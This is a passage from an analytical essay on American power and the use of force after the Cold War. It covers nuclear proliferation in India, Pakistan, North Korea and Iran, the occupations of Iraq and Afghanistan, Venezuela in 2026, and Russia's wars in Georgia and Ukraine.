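Farmers, exporters and many of the 1.2 million Indian Americans wanted the sanctions lifted. More than a quarter of the House had joined a group that promoted relations with India. Senator Richard Lugar worried that sanctions might destabilise Pakistan, which was more dangerous now that it had nuclear weapons.

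After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration lifted sanctions against India and Pakistan. It already wanted closer ties with India, and it now needed Pakistan's help for the war in Afghanistan. Secretary of State Colin Powell explained that "we will stand by our friends who stand by us", as quoted in International Information Programs' *Bush Lifts Sanctions Against India, Pakistan* (2001), a government release. The Arms Control Association reported that India's finance minister said sanctions "had no meaning" for his country's economy except in certain defence supplies. Both countries stopped testing, but neither signed the test ban or gave up a weapon.

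Washington then went further for India. Under an agreement that Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced in 2005, India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspectors and kept the others for military use. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries formed in response to India's 1974 test, exempted India from its trade restrictions at Washington's request. Congress approved the deal within weeks.

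Supporters of the deal said it put more of India's nuclear industry under inspection and gained the United States a partner against China. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, and that other governments would conclude they could wait out American anger. Pakistan asked for the same terms and did not get them. By 2025 India and Pakistan each had about 170 to 180 warheads, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The United States could have kept up the pressure on both for longer, but it put other goals in its relations with them first.

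### North Korea and the strike that did not happen

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks compliance, found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In the spring of 1994 the country unloaded spent fuel from its Yongbyon reactor. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs.

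William Perry, the American defense secretary, had the Pentagon plan an attack on Yongbyon with cruise missiles and aircraft. He was confident it would destroy the reactor, but he feared North Korea would respond with a general war. Seoul, the South Korean capital, lies within range of artillery across the border. The journalist Don Oberdorfer later reported that the military expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days of such a war. North Korea probably had at most one or two bombs at the time, so its conventional forces were the main deterrent.

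Clinton's advisers were discussing reinforcements on 16 June when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, would freeze the programme. The resulting Agreed Framework of October 1994 had four main parts:

1. North Korea shut the reactor and its plutonium plant, under the eyes of inspectors, and would eventually dismantle them.
2. An American-led consortium would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with 2003 as the target date.
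3. Until then it would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.
4. The two governments would move towards normal relations.

Neither side fully kept its commitments. The oil often arrived late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly bought equipment for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb, with help from the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. After American diplomats confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, Washington and its partners stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty. The agreement did delay the bomb, because North Korea had separated no more plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years.

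North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. The explosion was small, probably less than a kiloton, and even China voted for the sanctions that followed. But China kept up enough trade to stop North Korea from collapsing on its border. By the end of 2017 North Korea had carried out six tests and launched a missile that could probably reach most of the United States. President Trump met its leader, Kim Jong Un, three times in 2018 and 2019, but they reached no agreement on disarmament. The Stockholm institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. The total for 2026 is probably higher, since production has continued.

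### Monteiro's explanation

Many of the scholars who thought unipolarity would last also expected it to be peaceful. Monteiro argued that it gives the strongest state and certain weak states reasons to fight each other:

1. During the Cold War, a weak state that feared one superpower could turn to the other. That option disappeared with the Soviet Union. After the Gulf War, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."
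2. Most weak states accept the leader's wishes, because resisting is dangerous. A few refuse, typically because the leader protects a neighbour with whom they have a quarrel.
3. These states can rely only on themselves. Their best hope of deterring the leader is a nuclear weapon that can survive an attack.
4. The leader would lose most of its power to coerce such a state once the weapon existed, so it demands that the programme stop.
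5. Giving in means certain vulnerability, and refusing carries only a risk of war, so the weak state may refuse. The leader must then fight or let it succeed.

A war against one such state also gives the others a reason to get nuclear weapons faster. Monteiro notes that two weeks after Baghdad fell in 2003, North Korean officials told American diplomats that their country had nuclear weapons. In his view, the United States can avoid this cycle of wars only by showing great restraint or withdrawing from other regions altogether, and withdrawal would leave the states there to fight each other.

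The argument fits North Korea and Iran, but it does not explain why India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons. India feared China and Pakistan, while Pakistan feared India and had been an American ally against the Soviet Union. North Korea's uranium programme also fits the argument poorly, because it seems to have begun in the late 1990s, when Washington was offering fuel and reactors under the Agreed Framework. That agreement also shows that the leading power can try to end a weapons programme by offering aid. Monteiro (2014) extended the argument in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* and concluded that American military superiority could last a long time but would bring frequent wars.

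### Wohlforth's criticism and the count of nuclear states

Monteiro's article challenged Wohlforth's claim that unipolarity is peaceful. Wohlforth called the article brilliant but raised several objections. In Wohlforth (2012), *Article Review 17*, he asked for more evidence from cases such as Afghanistan, where he found it hard to connect the theory to what the Taliban, al-Qaeda or the White House did. Most of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents, but the theory is about states. He also wanted comparisons with other periods, since weak states have always struggled to find reliable protectors.

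Wohlforth objected most strongly to the claim that unipolarity is not peaceful. By almost every measure, including the number of people killed, he considered the years after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern system of states began. Monteiro had calculated that great powers spent 18 percent of years at war before 1945, 16 percent in the Cold War and 59 percent from 1990 to 2011. Wohlforth called this a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan".

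The measure exaggerates the change because its Cold War figure averages two superpowers, and the American wars in Korea and Vietnam account for 13 of the 14 years of war it counts. The United States alone was at war for about 30 percent of the Cold War, so its rate roughly doubled afterwards instead of nearly quadrupling. That increase still needs explaining. Wohlforth thought unipolarity had allowed the American interventions but not required them, so Washington could learn to avoid them.

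He did not dispute what Monteiro said about nuclear weapons, but the comparison he demanded is easy to make there. Between 1949 and 1989, eight countries acquired a bomb or the ability to assemble one: the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan. Only North Korea has done so since. These numbers are not evidence that unipolarity sped up the spread of the bomb, though the countries with the strongest motives and the best laboratories may simply have acquired it early. Monteiro's argument is better at predicting which countries seek the bomb. After 1990 the most determined were Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria and North Korea, all hostile to Washington.

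### Countries that gave up the bomb

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left about 1,900 long-range warheads in Ukraine, about 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 81 in Belarus. Moscow kept the launch codes, though Ukraine could probably have taken full control of its warheads eventually. John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia. Washington and Moscow instead pressed all three countries to give up the weapons, and offered reactor fuel, money for dismantling and acceptance as normal members of the international community. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders but not to defend them. Russia broke that promise in 2014.

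The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 for an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. On 11 May 1995 they made it permanent without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers promised to conclude a test ban and to keep working towards disarmament. India objected that this also made the privilege of the five recognised nuclear powers permanent, and on 11 May 1998 it began a series of nuclear tests.

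In December 2003 Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after months of secret talks with American and British officials. Two months earlier, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to him from Khan's network. Bush credited the invasion of Iraq for Gaddafi's decision, but Gaddafi had been seeking an end to sanctions since the 1990s. He was also far from building a bomb, as many of his centrifuge parts were still in their crates.

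In 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, NATO bombed his forces under a Security Council mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. In March, North Korea's foreign ministry had said that Washington had coaxed Libya into disarming and then attacked it. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, drew a similar lesson. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons twice by then, so the intervention does not explain its programme. But it made American offers of security in exchange for disarmament harder to believe, and John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, added to the doubt in 2018 by proposing Libya as the model for North Korea.

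### The attacks on Iran

Iran denied wanting a bomb, but inspectors concluded that it had run an organised weapons programme until 2003. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited enrichment to 3.67 percent, the level for power stations, in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran then enriched uranium far beyond the limit. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. This contained about 265 kilograms of the fissile isotope, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's estimate of 25 kilograms each. Enriching it to the 90 percent used in weapons would take only about 1 percent of the work needed to reach that level from natural uranium.

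The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing the next day. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping its largest conventional bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and firing missiles at Isfahan. Trump said the nuclear programme was "obliterated". A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed it by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years.

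The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Destroying the nuclear programme was one of their main stated aims, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran’s enriched uranium?*, which relays a Reuters report. Heavy fighting wound down in April without a settlement. The Trump administration wanted Iran to hand over the enriched uranium, and in November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called giving it up a "red line".

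By then, nobody outside Iran could say how much of the programme survived. Inspectors had been unable to confirm the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of some 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They had also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it a day before they were due to visit, and the bombing prevented the visit, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that most people believed the stockpile was still near Isfahan.

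In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council was unlikely to act, since Russia and China had voted against the report and can veto any resolution. Iran refuses to admit inspectors to the bombed sites, arguing that the United States could use their findings to choose targets. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes.

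People who defend the attacks argue that they made an Iranian bomb less likely. Iran lost most of its known centrifuges and many senior scientists, and Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme so deeply that an attempt to finish a weapon might only bring more airstrikes. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial, says that the stockpile was the reason for the strikes and that openness would be Iran's best protection. Syria supports their case, because it never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

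Iran's experience lends support to Monteiro's opposing argument. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, and it had not built one when two nuclear powers attacked it twice. Its missiles and allies had failed to protect it, while North Korea, which had a bomb, was left alone. There is a precedent in Iraq, where Israel destroyed a reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much larger weapons programme.

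The attacks almost certainly lengthened the time Iran would need to build an arsenal. The delay may be short for a single crude bomb, if Iran can still reach the uranium and has a few working centrifuges that nobody has found. The attacks also strengthened Iran's reasons for wanting nuclear weapons and ended the inspections most likely to reveal an attempt to build them.

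## Iraq and Afghanistan: military victory without political control

In 2001 and 2003 the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons to protect it. In Afghanistan the United States needed only 300 special forces soldiers, with aircraft, guided bombs and its local allies, the Northern Alliance, according to Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003). The Taliban lost their last major city within two months. In Iraq, American troops took Baghdad in three weeks. In *The Wages of War*, Conetta (2003) counted about 201 coalition deaths up to 1 May 2003, 148 of them American, and estimated that 11,000 to 15,000 Iraqis died.

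The United States then kept troops in Iraq for more than eight years and in Afghanistan for twenty, but the Taliban are back in power in Kabul, and Shia parties, several of them close to Iran, have led every Iraqi government since 2005. According to *Revisions in Need of Revising*, an essay written two years after the invasion of Iraq, Pentagon planners assumed that American forces there might fall to 35,000 by the autumn of 2003. There were 150,000 in January 2005.

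### What an occupier needs

An army stops fighting when it loses its commanders, communications and supplies, and American aircraft could destroy these in days. Governing means getting millions of people to obey the law every day, for which an occupier needs four things:

1. People on the ground. A bomber can destroy a ministry, but it cannot guard a market or settle a dispute over land.
2. Local information. Insurgents look like everyone else, and usually only their neighbours can identify them.
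3. Local partners who want what the occupier wants. An official who lives off the occupier's money may prefer a long war to a victory.
4. A credible promise to stay, or to leave behind a government that will last.

Whether villagers inform on insurgents depends on whether they expect the government to last. Suppose a villager who informs gains b if the government still holds the village next year and loses c if the insurgents return. If s is the chance that the government holds, informing is worthwhile only when s × b > (1 − s) × c, or s > c / (b + c). If the loss is ten times the gain, the villager must be about 91 percent sure that the government will hold. Soldiers deciding whether to defend an isolated outpost face a similar choice.

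Staying long enough to convince people is hard, because a long occupation angers the population and voters at home grow tired of it. In the summer of 2003, Byman, an American political scientist, warned that troops might have to remain in Iraq for a decade or more, and said political leaders should tell the public so.

### Twenty for every thousand

The upper end of Posen's rule of thumb for keeping order comes from James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he argued that the force an occupier needs depends on how many people it has to protect, and hardly at all on the number of guerrillas. Britain used about 111,000 soldiers and police for 5.5 million people in Malaya in 1952, and about 32,000 for 1.6 million in Northern Ireland, or about 20 per 1,000 people in both places. He presented these cases as illustrations, and said that having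 enough troops was necessary for success but not sufficient.

In 2003 he applied the ratio to Iraq, in an essay that OxBlog (2003) quotes:

1. Iraq had nearly 25 million people, so 20 per 1,000 meant 500,000 troops.
2. Soldiers have to go home to rest and retrain. If each unit spends six months in Iraq and 24 months elsewhere, only a fifth of the force is in Iraq at any time, so the force must number 2.5 million.

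The whole American military had little more than half that many people on active duty, and foreign troops in Iraq numbered less than a third of the 500,000. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003) reported 6 foreign troops per 1,000 inhabitants in Iraq that October and 0.5 in Afghanistan. The article did not present these ratios as a concern and described most of Iraq as at peace.

The American army and marines recommended 20 troops per 1,000 residents in their 2006 counterinsurgency manual. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) notes that this figure rested on 13 cases. McGrath examined seven operations in *Troop Density* and thought some of the assumptions behind the figure were questionable. The largest test, *Force Sizing for Stability Operations* (Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues, 2010), analysed 41 conflicts for the Pentagon. It estimated that a counterinsurgent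 has a 50 percent chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 residents and a 75 percent chance with 40. Interpolating between these estimates gives only about a 55 percent chance with 20.

Even these odds are generous, because Kneece and colleagues counted a stalemate as a success. They also used only the population of the areas where the fighting took place. They acknowledge that other research organisations, which mostly used whole countries and counted political results, reached different findings. They report four defeats among the conflicts above 20 per 1,000, but their breakdown of the same group implies seven.

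| Operation | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, after 1945 | 2.2 | Order held |
| Iraq, foreign troops only, October 2003 | 6 | The insurgency grew |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | An election in 1966, after which the Americans left |
| Malaya, 1952 | 20 | Britain defeated the insurgents |
| Iraq, all forces including Iraqis, 2007–08 | 20 | Violence fell, and returned by 2014 |
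| Algeria, French peak | Nearly 60 | France gave up the country in 1962 |

The Algerian figure comes from a U.S. Army article, and the others from Quinlivan, StrategyPage and Kneece and colleagues. The rule is a poor guide to who wins, but it is more useful for showing that no foreign army by itself could have supplied enough troops for Iraq or Afghanistan. The Heritage Foundation's *Post-Conflict Operations from Europe to Iraq* argues that 300,000 troops would probably have had as much difficulty as 100,000, which may be true if none of them spoke Arabic. Most of the force had to be local, and Quinlivan concluded that Iraq needed Iraqi security forces quickly.

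### Iraq without its army

On 16 May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American diplomat who headed the occupation authority in Iraq, ordered the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath party removed from public employment. The order also barred all party members from the top three layers of management in every ministry, university and state hospital. A week later, shortly before Quinlivan's essay appeared, Bremer dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. The armed forces had almost 400,000 people on their rolls before the war.

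Many Iraqis had joined the Baath Party for their careers. It had about 2 million members in a population of 24 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and a teacher who became a full member could receive a bonus of ten times the monthly salary. The order barring senior party members from government jobs therefore removed thousands of teachers and most of the managers who knew how the ministries worked. The order dissolving the army left several hundred thousand trained soldiers without pay. Some of the officers joined the insurgency, and a few later held senior posts in the Islamic State.

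Bremer replied that the army had already gone home, that looters had stripped its bases, and that recalling Saddam's mostly Sunni officers would have turned the Shia majority and the Kurds against the occupation. He was right that few units remained intact, but he could have kept paying the soldiers while choosing whom to recall. After protests, the authority did begin paying them within weeks.

### The Afghan army

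In Afghanistan the United States built an army from scratch. By 2021 it had provided nearly $90 billion, including 600,000 weapons, 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that the 300,000-member force collapsed that August during an 11-day offensive. Some of the 300,000 did not exist. Task & Purpose notes that commanders listed "ghost soldiers" to collect their money and equipment.

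Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to oversee how the government spent the money. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) blames the design of the army as well as the American departure. The Americans had modelled it on their own, so it depended on air strikes, helicopters and a complicated supply system. Because American troops fought better, they often led missions or filled gaps, which gave the Afghans less practice. No Afghan unit was rated higher than "independent with advisors" before it took over responsibility for security.

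The army then lost its supports one after another:

1. In February 2020 the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban to withdraw. American aircraft, which had carried out 7,423 strikes in 2019, now struck far less often.
2. In May 2021 President Biden's government pulled out the contractors who repaired Afghan aircraft, although nobody expected the Afghan air force to manage alone before 2030. Within months 60 percent of its American Black Hawk helicopters could not fly, according to *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force*, an article from the US Air Force's university.
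3. Units that depended on air supply ran short of ammunition, food and water.
4. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists from particular ethnic groups.
5. The Taliban negotiated surrenders district by district, and each one made the next more likely.

Biden blamed the Afghans, whose leaders, he said, "gave up and fled the country". But about 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died in the war by then, so unwillingness to fight explains little about the earlier years. SIGAR's interviews suggest that soldiers stopped fighting because their expectations changed. They had relied on the Americans to prevent heavy losses and to make the Afghan government pay them, and they learned from the 2020 agreement that this would end. Once they expected the government to fall, they had little reason to fight for it.

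The Pentagon and the State Department mostly refused to answer SIGAR's questions, and the Pentagon later disputed some of the agency's conclusions. But the weaknesses were known in Washington. Gene Aloise, the acting inspector general, said that "a lot of people knew this wasn't working" (Defense One, 2025).

### The surge of 2007

Iraq in 2007 provides the best evidence that the United States could sometimes govern what it had conquered. Sunni insurgents and Shia militias were fighting a civil war, and more than 1,500 civilians were dying each month. On 10 January President Bush announced that he would send about 30,000 more soldiers. General David Petraeus, the new commander, moved troops out of large fortified bases into small posts among the population. American military deaths fell from 126 in May to 23 in December, and averaged fewer than 11 a month from mid-2008.

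The reasons violence fell are disputed because other things changed at the same time. Sunni tribes that had supported the insurgency turned against al-Qaeda in a movement called the Awakening, and the Americans eventually paid about 100,000 of the tribes' men to serve as local guards, known as the "Sons of Iraq". By then militias had driven Sunnis and Shia out of many mixed districts of Baghdad, which left fewer people to attack. In August 2007 the largest Shia militia, the Mahdi Army, declared a ceasefire.

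In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro compared explanations for the fall in violence in Iraq, using declassified records of local violence and seventy interviews with coalition participants. They found little support for the view that violence fell because the militias had finished separating Sunnis and Shiites. They concluded that neither the surge nor the Awakening would have been enough without the other. Former insurgents told the Americans who the remaining fighters were and where they hid, and American soldiers protected the former insurgents from revenge.

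A 2012 post on the blog Musings on Iraq, *Critique of “Testing The Surge,” Article Misses Major Factors That Reduced Violence*, argued that Biddle and colleagues had misread the fighting in Baghdad as a relentless battle for territory. Small Wars Journal's *Why Did Violence Decline During the US “Surge” in Iraq?* gives more weight to the Shia victory in the civil war and to neighbouring states. Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, found in military incident records that violence had generally peaked before the surge, which makes it unlikely that the extra troops started the decline. The troops could still have made it deeper and longer. Biddle and colleagues' explanation also fits what an occupier needs, because information came from local partners, who needed protection before they would give it.

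The improvement lasted only while the Americans could protect these partners. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki, a Shia, saw the armed Sunni guards as a threat, and his government gave only some of them the jobs it had promised. In December 2011, the day after the last American troops left, the government issued an arrest warrant for the Sunni vice president. In June 2014 the Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, from an army the United States had spent more than $20 billion to build. Biddle and colleagues had warned that the method would not work elsewhere without a local equivalent of the Awakening.

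### What the wars cost

Estimates of the money spent differ by a factor of more than fifty, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $144.7 billion | Reconstruction of Afghanistan, 2002 to mid-2021 (SIGAR) |
| $763 billion | Other Pentagon spending on Afghanistan |
| $815 billion | The war in Iraq to 2014 (Congressional Research Service) |
| About $2.3 trillion | The war in Afghanistan and Pakistan to 2021 (Costs of War project) |
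| About $8 trillion | All wars since September 2001, with veterans' care until 2050 (Costs of War project) |

SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) notes that Afghan reconstruction cost far more than the Marshall Plan, even after adjusting for inflation. Arroyo (2025), in *Special Inspector General Publishes Afghanistan Audit*, gives a total of $148.2 billion, which includes spending after 2021. SIGAR attributed $26 billion to $29.2 billion, or up to a fifth of the money, to waste, fraud and abuse, according to The Media Line's *SIGAR Watchdog Final Report*. The Washington Times (2025) says $763 billion was spent arming Afghan forces, but that cannot be right, because it also puts the cost of the Afghan military at $88 billion. The $763 billion probably paid for America's own operations.

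Official totals leave out real costs, above all care for veterans. The Costs of War project, a group of researchers at Brown University, includes that care, along with interest on war borrowing and increases in the ordinary Pentagon budget. Its broadest total, $8 trillion, also covers Syria and about $1.1 trillion for security inside the United States. Some of that spending would have followed the attacks of September 2001 even without the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan.

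Nearly 4,500 American troops had died in Iraq by the end of 2011, and SIGAR counted 2,443 in Afghanistan. In 2021 the Costs of War project put direct deaths from violence at about 176,000 in Afghanistan and between 275,000 and 306,000 in Iraq, most of the Iraqis civilians. Such counts miss unrecorded deaths. Household surveys try to include them, but two surveys of Iraq covering almost the same period, from the invasion to mid-2006, estimated 151,000 and 601,000 violent deaths. Most researchers regard the lower figure, from the larger survey, as more reliable. Disease and the collapse of hospitals killed many more, but estimates of those deaths depend heavily on assumptions.

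### Did the wars cause American decline?

The cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did not by itself erode the American lead. At their most expensive, in 2008, the two wars took about 1.2 percent of American output, compared with 4.2 percent for Korea in 1952 and 2.3 percent for Vietnam in 1968. The Costs of War project estimates that the United States has spent about $5.8 trillion on the wars, excluding future veterans' care. That is about 1.8 percent of American output from 2002 to 2021, which totaled roughly $330 trillion.

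Even if the government had instead invested all $5.8 trillion at a generous return of 10 percent a year, American output in 2021 would have been only about $580 billion, or 2.4 percent, higher. China's economy would have been 75 percent as large as America's at market exchange rates, instead of 77 percent. The wars had a larger effect on public debt. If Washington borrowed the whole sum, they account for about 30 percent of the increase in federal debt held by investors over those twenty years.

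The attention that the wars took from Asia is harder to measure. President Obama announced a "pivot" to the region in November 2011, a month before the last troops left Iraq. By then China had fielded its first anti-ship ballistic missile, and the Pentagon had spent more than $40 billion on vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs but would be of little use in a naval war. But the economic growth that paid for China's missiles did not depend on how much attention American officials gave to Asia.

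Trust in the United States fell sharply at first. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Germans with a favourable view of the country fell from 60 percent in 2002 to 30 percent in 2007, but recovered to 64 percent in 2009, after Obama took office. In Turkey it fell from 30 to 9 percent and hardly recovered. Governments that had opposed the war in the Security Council in 2003 kept cooperating with Washington, but distrust persisted among their voters and parliaments. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against joining American strikes on Syria, and the prime minister, David Cameron, blamed public distrust left by the Iraq war.

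The wars did little to shrink the American lead, but they made the United States less able to use it, because neither voters nor allies wanted another occupation.

### Venezuela without an occupation

On 3 January 2026 American commandos captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and took him to New York to face drug charges. Ynet's *40 reported killed in Venezuela raid as Trump leans toward Maduro successor* gave an early reported death toll of 40. President Trump said that the United States would "run" the country until a transition, but he left no troops there. Quinlivan's ratio would have required 620,000 troops for Venezuela's population of about 31 million.

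In Venezuela, Washington kept the old government in place, the opposite of Bremer's choice in Iraq. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with the support of his defence and interior ministers. According to Long War Journal's *US seizes more tankers, courts oil companies as post-Maduro Venezuela takes shape* (2026), a secret CIA assessment had judged members of the regime the most stable option for a temporary government. Trump warned that if Rodríguez did not do "what's right", she would pay a price "probably bigger than Maduro".

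The United States enforced its demands on Venezuela from the sea. CNN Chile's *Trump busca un gobierno interino en Venezuela tras la captura de Maduro* (2026) describes a large fleet offshore and a blockade of the tankers carrying Venezuela's oil, its main source of income. By 9 January the United States had seized five tankers, including one in the Atlantic under a Russian flag. Russia called that piracy but did not stop it. The blockade is an example of Posen's command of the commons, used against a country that cannot fight back at sea.

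Washington gained a good deal of influence this way. Runrun.es' *Claves* (2026), citing The New York Times, reported in July that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had been supervising Venezuela's administration since the raid, and TIME headlined an article *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* (2026). But by then Rodríguez had also made more than 50 appointments of her own, according to Fermín's *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026), and was building a government whose members would owe their jobs to her.

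The operation avoided the burdens of an occupation because its aims were much more limited. American officials put administrative stability and oil ahead of an early return to democracy. The constitution calls for a new election within a month when the presidency falls vacant, according to La Nación's *¿Quién gobierna Venezuela tras la captura de Maduro?*, but none followed. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) found no clear plan for what would follow Rodríguez's 180-day term, which ran out in July, nine days after an earthquake killed more than 2,500 people. In October, The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026) still listed Rodríguez and the generals first in its account of who held power.

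The method also depends on someone inside the country who will cooperate. The United States found one in Venezuela but not in Iran, where its air attacks of the same year produced no leader willing to hand over the uranium. Even in Venezuela, a blockade can punish the government for selling oil to buyers Washington opposes, but it cannot create the honest police and fair courts that the United States spent twenty years trying to build in Afghanistan.

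## Russia's use of force from Georgia to Ukraine

The American blockade of Venezuela worked partly because no rival could send a large force to the Caribbean. Russia had a similar advantage along its own borders. In 2021 it produced about 2 percent of world output at market exchange rates, and its military budget was less than a tenth of America's. Yet from 2008 onwards it redrew the borders of Georgia and Ukraine by force. The United States opposed it each time but has not restored the earlier borders.

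Russian troops could reach Georgia and Ukraine by land, while American troops would have had to cross an ocean. Moscow also cared more than Washington about who governed there, and both sides had nuclear weapons. Suppose a government will accept a risk of nuclear war over a dispute only if that risk is below V/C, where V is the value it places on winning and C is the harm it would suffer in such a war. If winning is worth a fiftieth of that harm to Moscow and a thousandth to Washington, Moscow will accept a risk of up to 2 percent and Washington only 0.1 percent. Moscow can then invade at a risk of perhaps 1 percent, and Washington will not send troops in reply. Washington can still take smaller steps, such as supplying weapons a few types at a time.

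### From Munich to Bucharest

NATO had 16 members when the Cold War ended. It admitted three former Soviet allies in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004, including the Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union. Most of them wanted to join because they feared Russia. George Kennan, the American diplomat who had devised the Cold War policy of containment, called enlargement a "fateful error" in 1997.

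Russian president Vladimir Putin (2007) attacked the American position in *Speech and the Following Discussion at the Munich Conference on Security Policy*. He defined a unipolar world as "one center of authority, one center of force, one center of decision-making", which is close to Bostrom's singleton and goes far beyond what political scientists mean by a single pole. He thought such a world was unacceptable, and also impossible because no state had enough resources to run it. He also called NATO's enlargement a "serious provocation" that broke an assurance given in 1990. The assurance he quoted came from a speech about NATO troops in eastern Germany, and no treaty ruled out new members.

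In August 2007 the American writer Robert Kagan, in *The Return of History*, still called the world unipolar but said that predominance "is not the same thing as omnipotence". A year later Russia won a war against Georgia, on its own border, though the United States was still the strongest state.

In April 2008 President Bush asked a NATO summit in Bucharest to give Ukraine and Georgia a Membership Action Plan, a formal step towards joining. Germany, France and some smaller members refused because they thought neither country was ready and the plan could antagonise Russia, according to Christian Today's *NATO promises Ukraine and Georgia entry one day*. As a compromise, NATO (2008) announced that both countries "will become members" but set no date. William Burns, the American ambassador in Moscow, had warned Washington that winter that Ukrainian membership was the "brightest of all redlines"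 for the Russian elite. The compromise crossed that line but did not protect either country, because NATO's promise of mutual defence covers only members.

### Georgia, 2008

Georgia had lost control of two regions, South Ossetia and Abkhazia, in the early 1990s. Russia kept peacekeepers in both and gave most of the inhabitants Russian passports. In July 2008 more than 8,000 Russian troops rehearsed an intervention near the border, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia-Georgia Conflict in August 2008*. On the night of 7 August, after days of shelling by both sides, Georgia sent its army into South Ossetia. Russia responded with air strikes and an invasion. Within three days it held most of South Ossetia, and it then occupied Georgian towns outside the region. Later that month it recognised both regions as independent states.

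The United States had advised Georgia not to fight. An American official's Senate testimony, *The Current Situation in Georgia and Implications for U.S. Policy* (2008), blamed Russian provocation and "a serious Georgian miscalculation". An inquiry for the European Union found in 2009 that Georgia's attack had started the open war and had no legal justification, and that Russia's response had gone far beyond defending its peacekeepers.

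The United States flew 2,000 Georgian soldiers home from Iraq and pledged $1 billion in aid. It did not call for sanctions, partly because it wanted Russian help with Afghanistan and Iran. Its main penalty was to withdraw from Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia, which President Obama resubmitted in May 2010. Moscow could reasonably conclude that a short war against a neighbour outside NATO would damage its relations with the United States for less than two years. The American analyst Ronald Asmus predicted at the time that "the next target for Moscow will be Ukraine".

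### Crimea and the Donbas, 2014

In 2010 Ukraine passed a law that ruled out joining any military alliance. Three years later its president, Viktor Yanukovych, dropped a trade and political agreement with the European Union under Russian pressure. Months of protest followed, and he fled Kyiv in February 2014. Within a week Russian soldiers without insignia had seized the parliament in Crimea, where Russia already had a naval base, and in March Russia annexed the peninsula. In April armed groups with Russian support took over towns in the Donbas, Ukraine's eastern industrial region. When the Ukrainian army came close to defeating them that August, Russia sent in regular troops.

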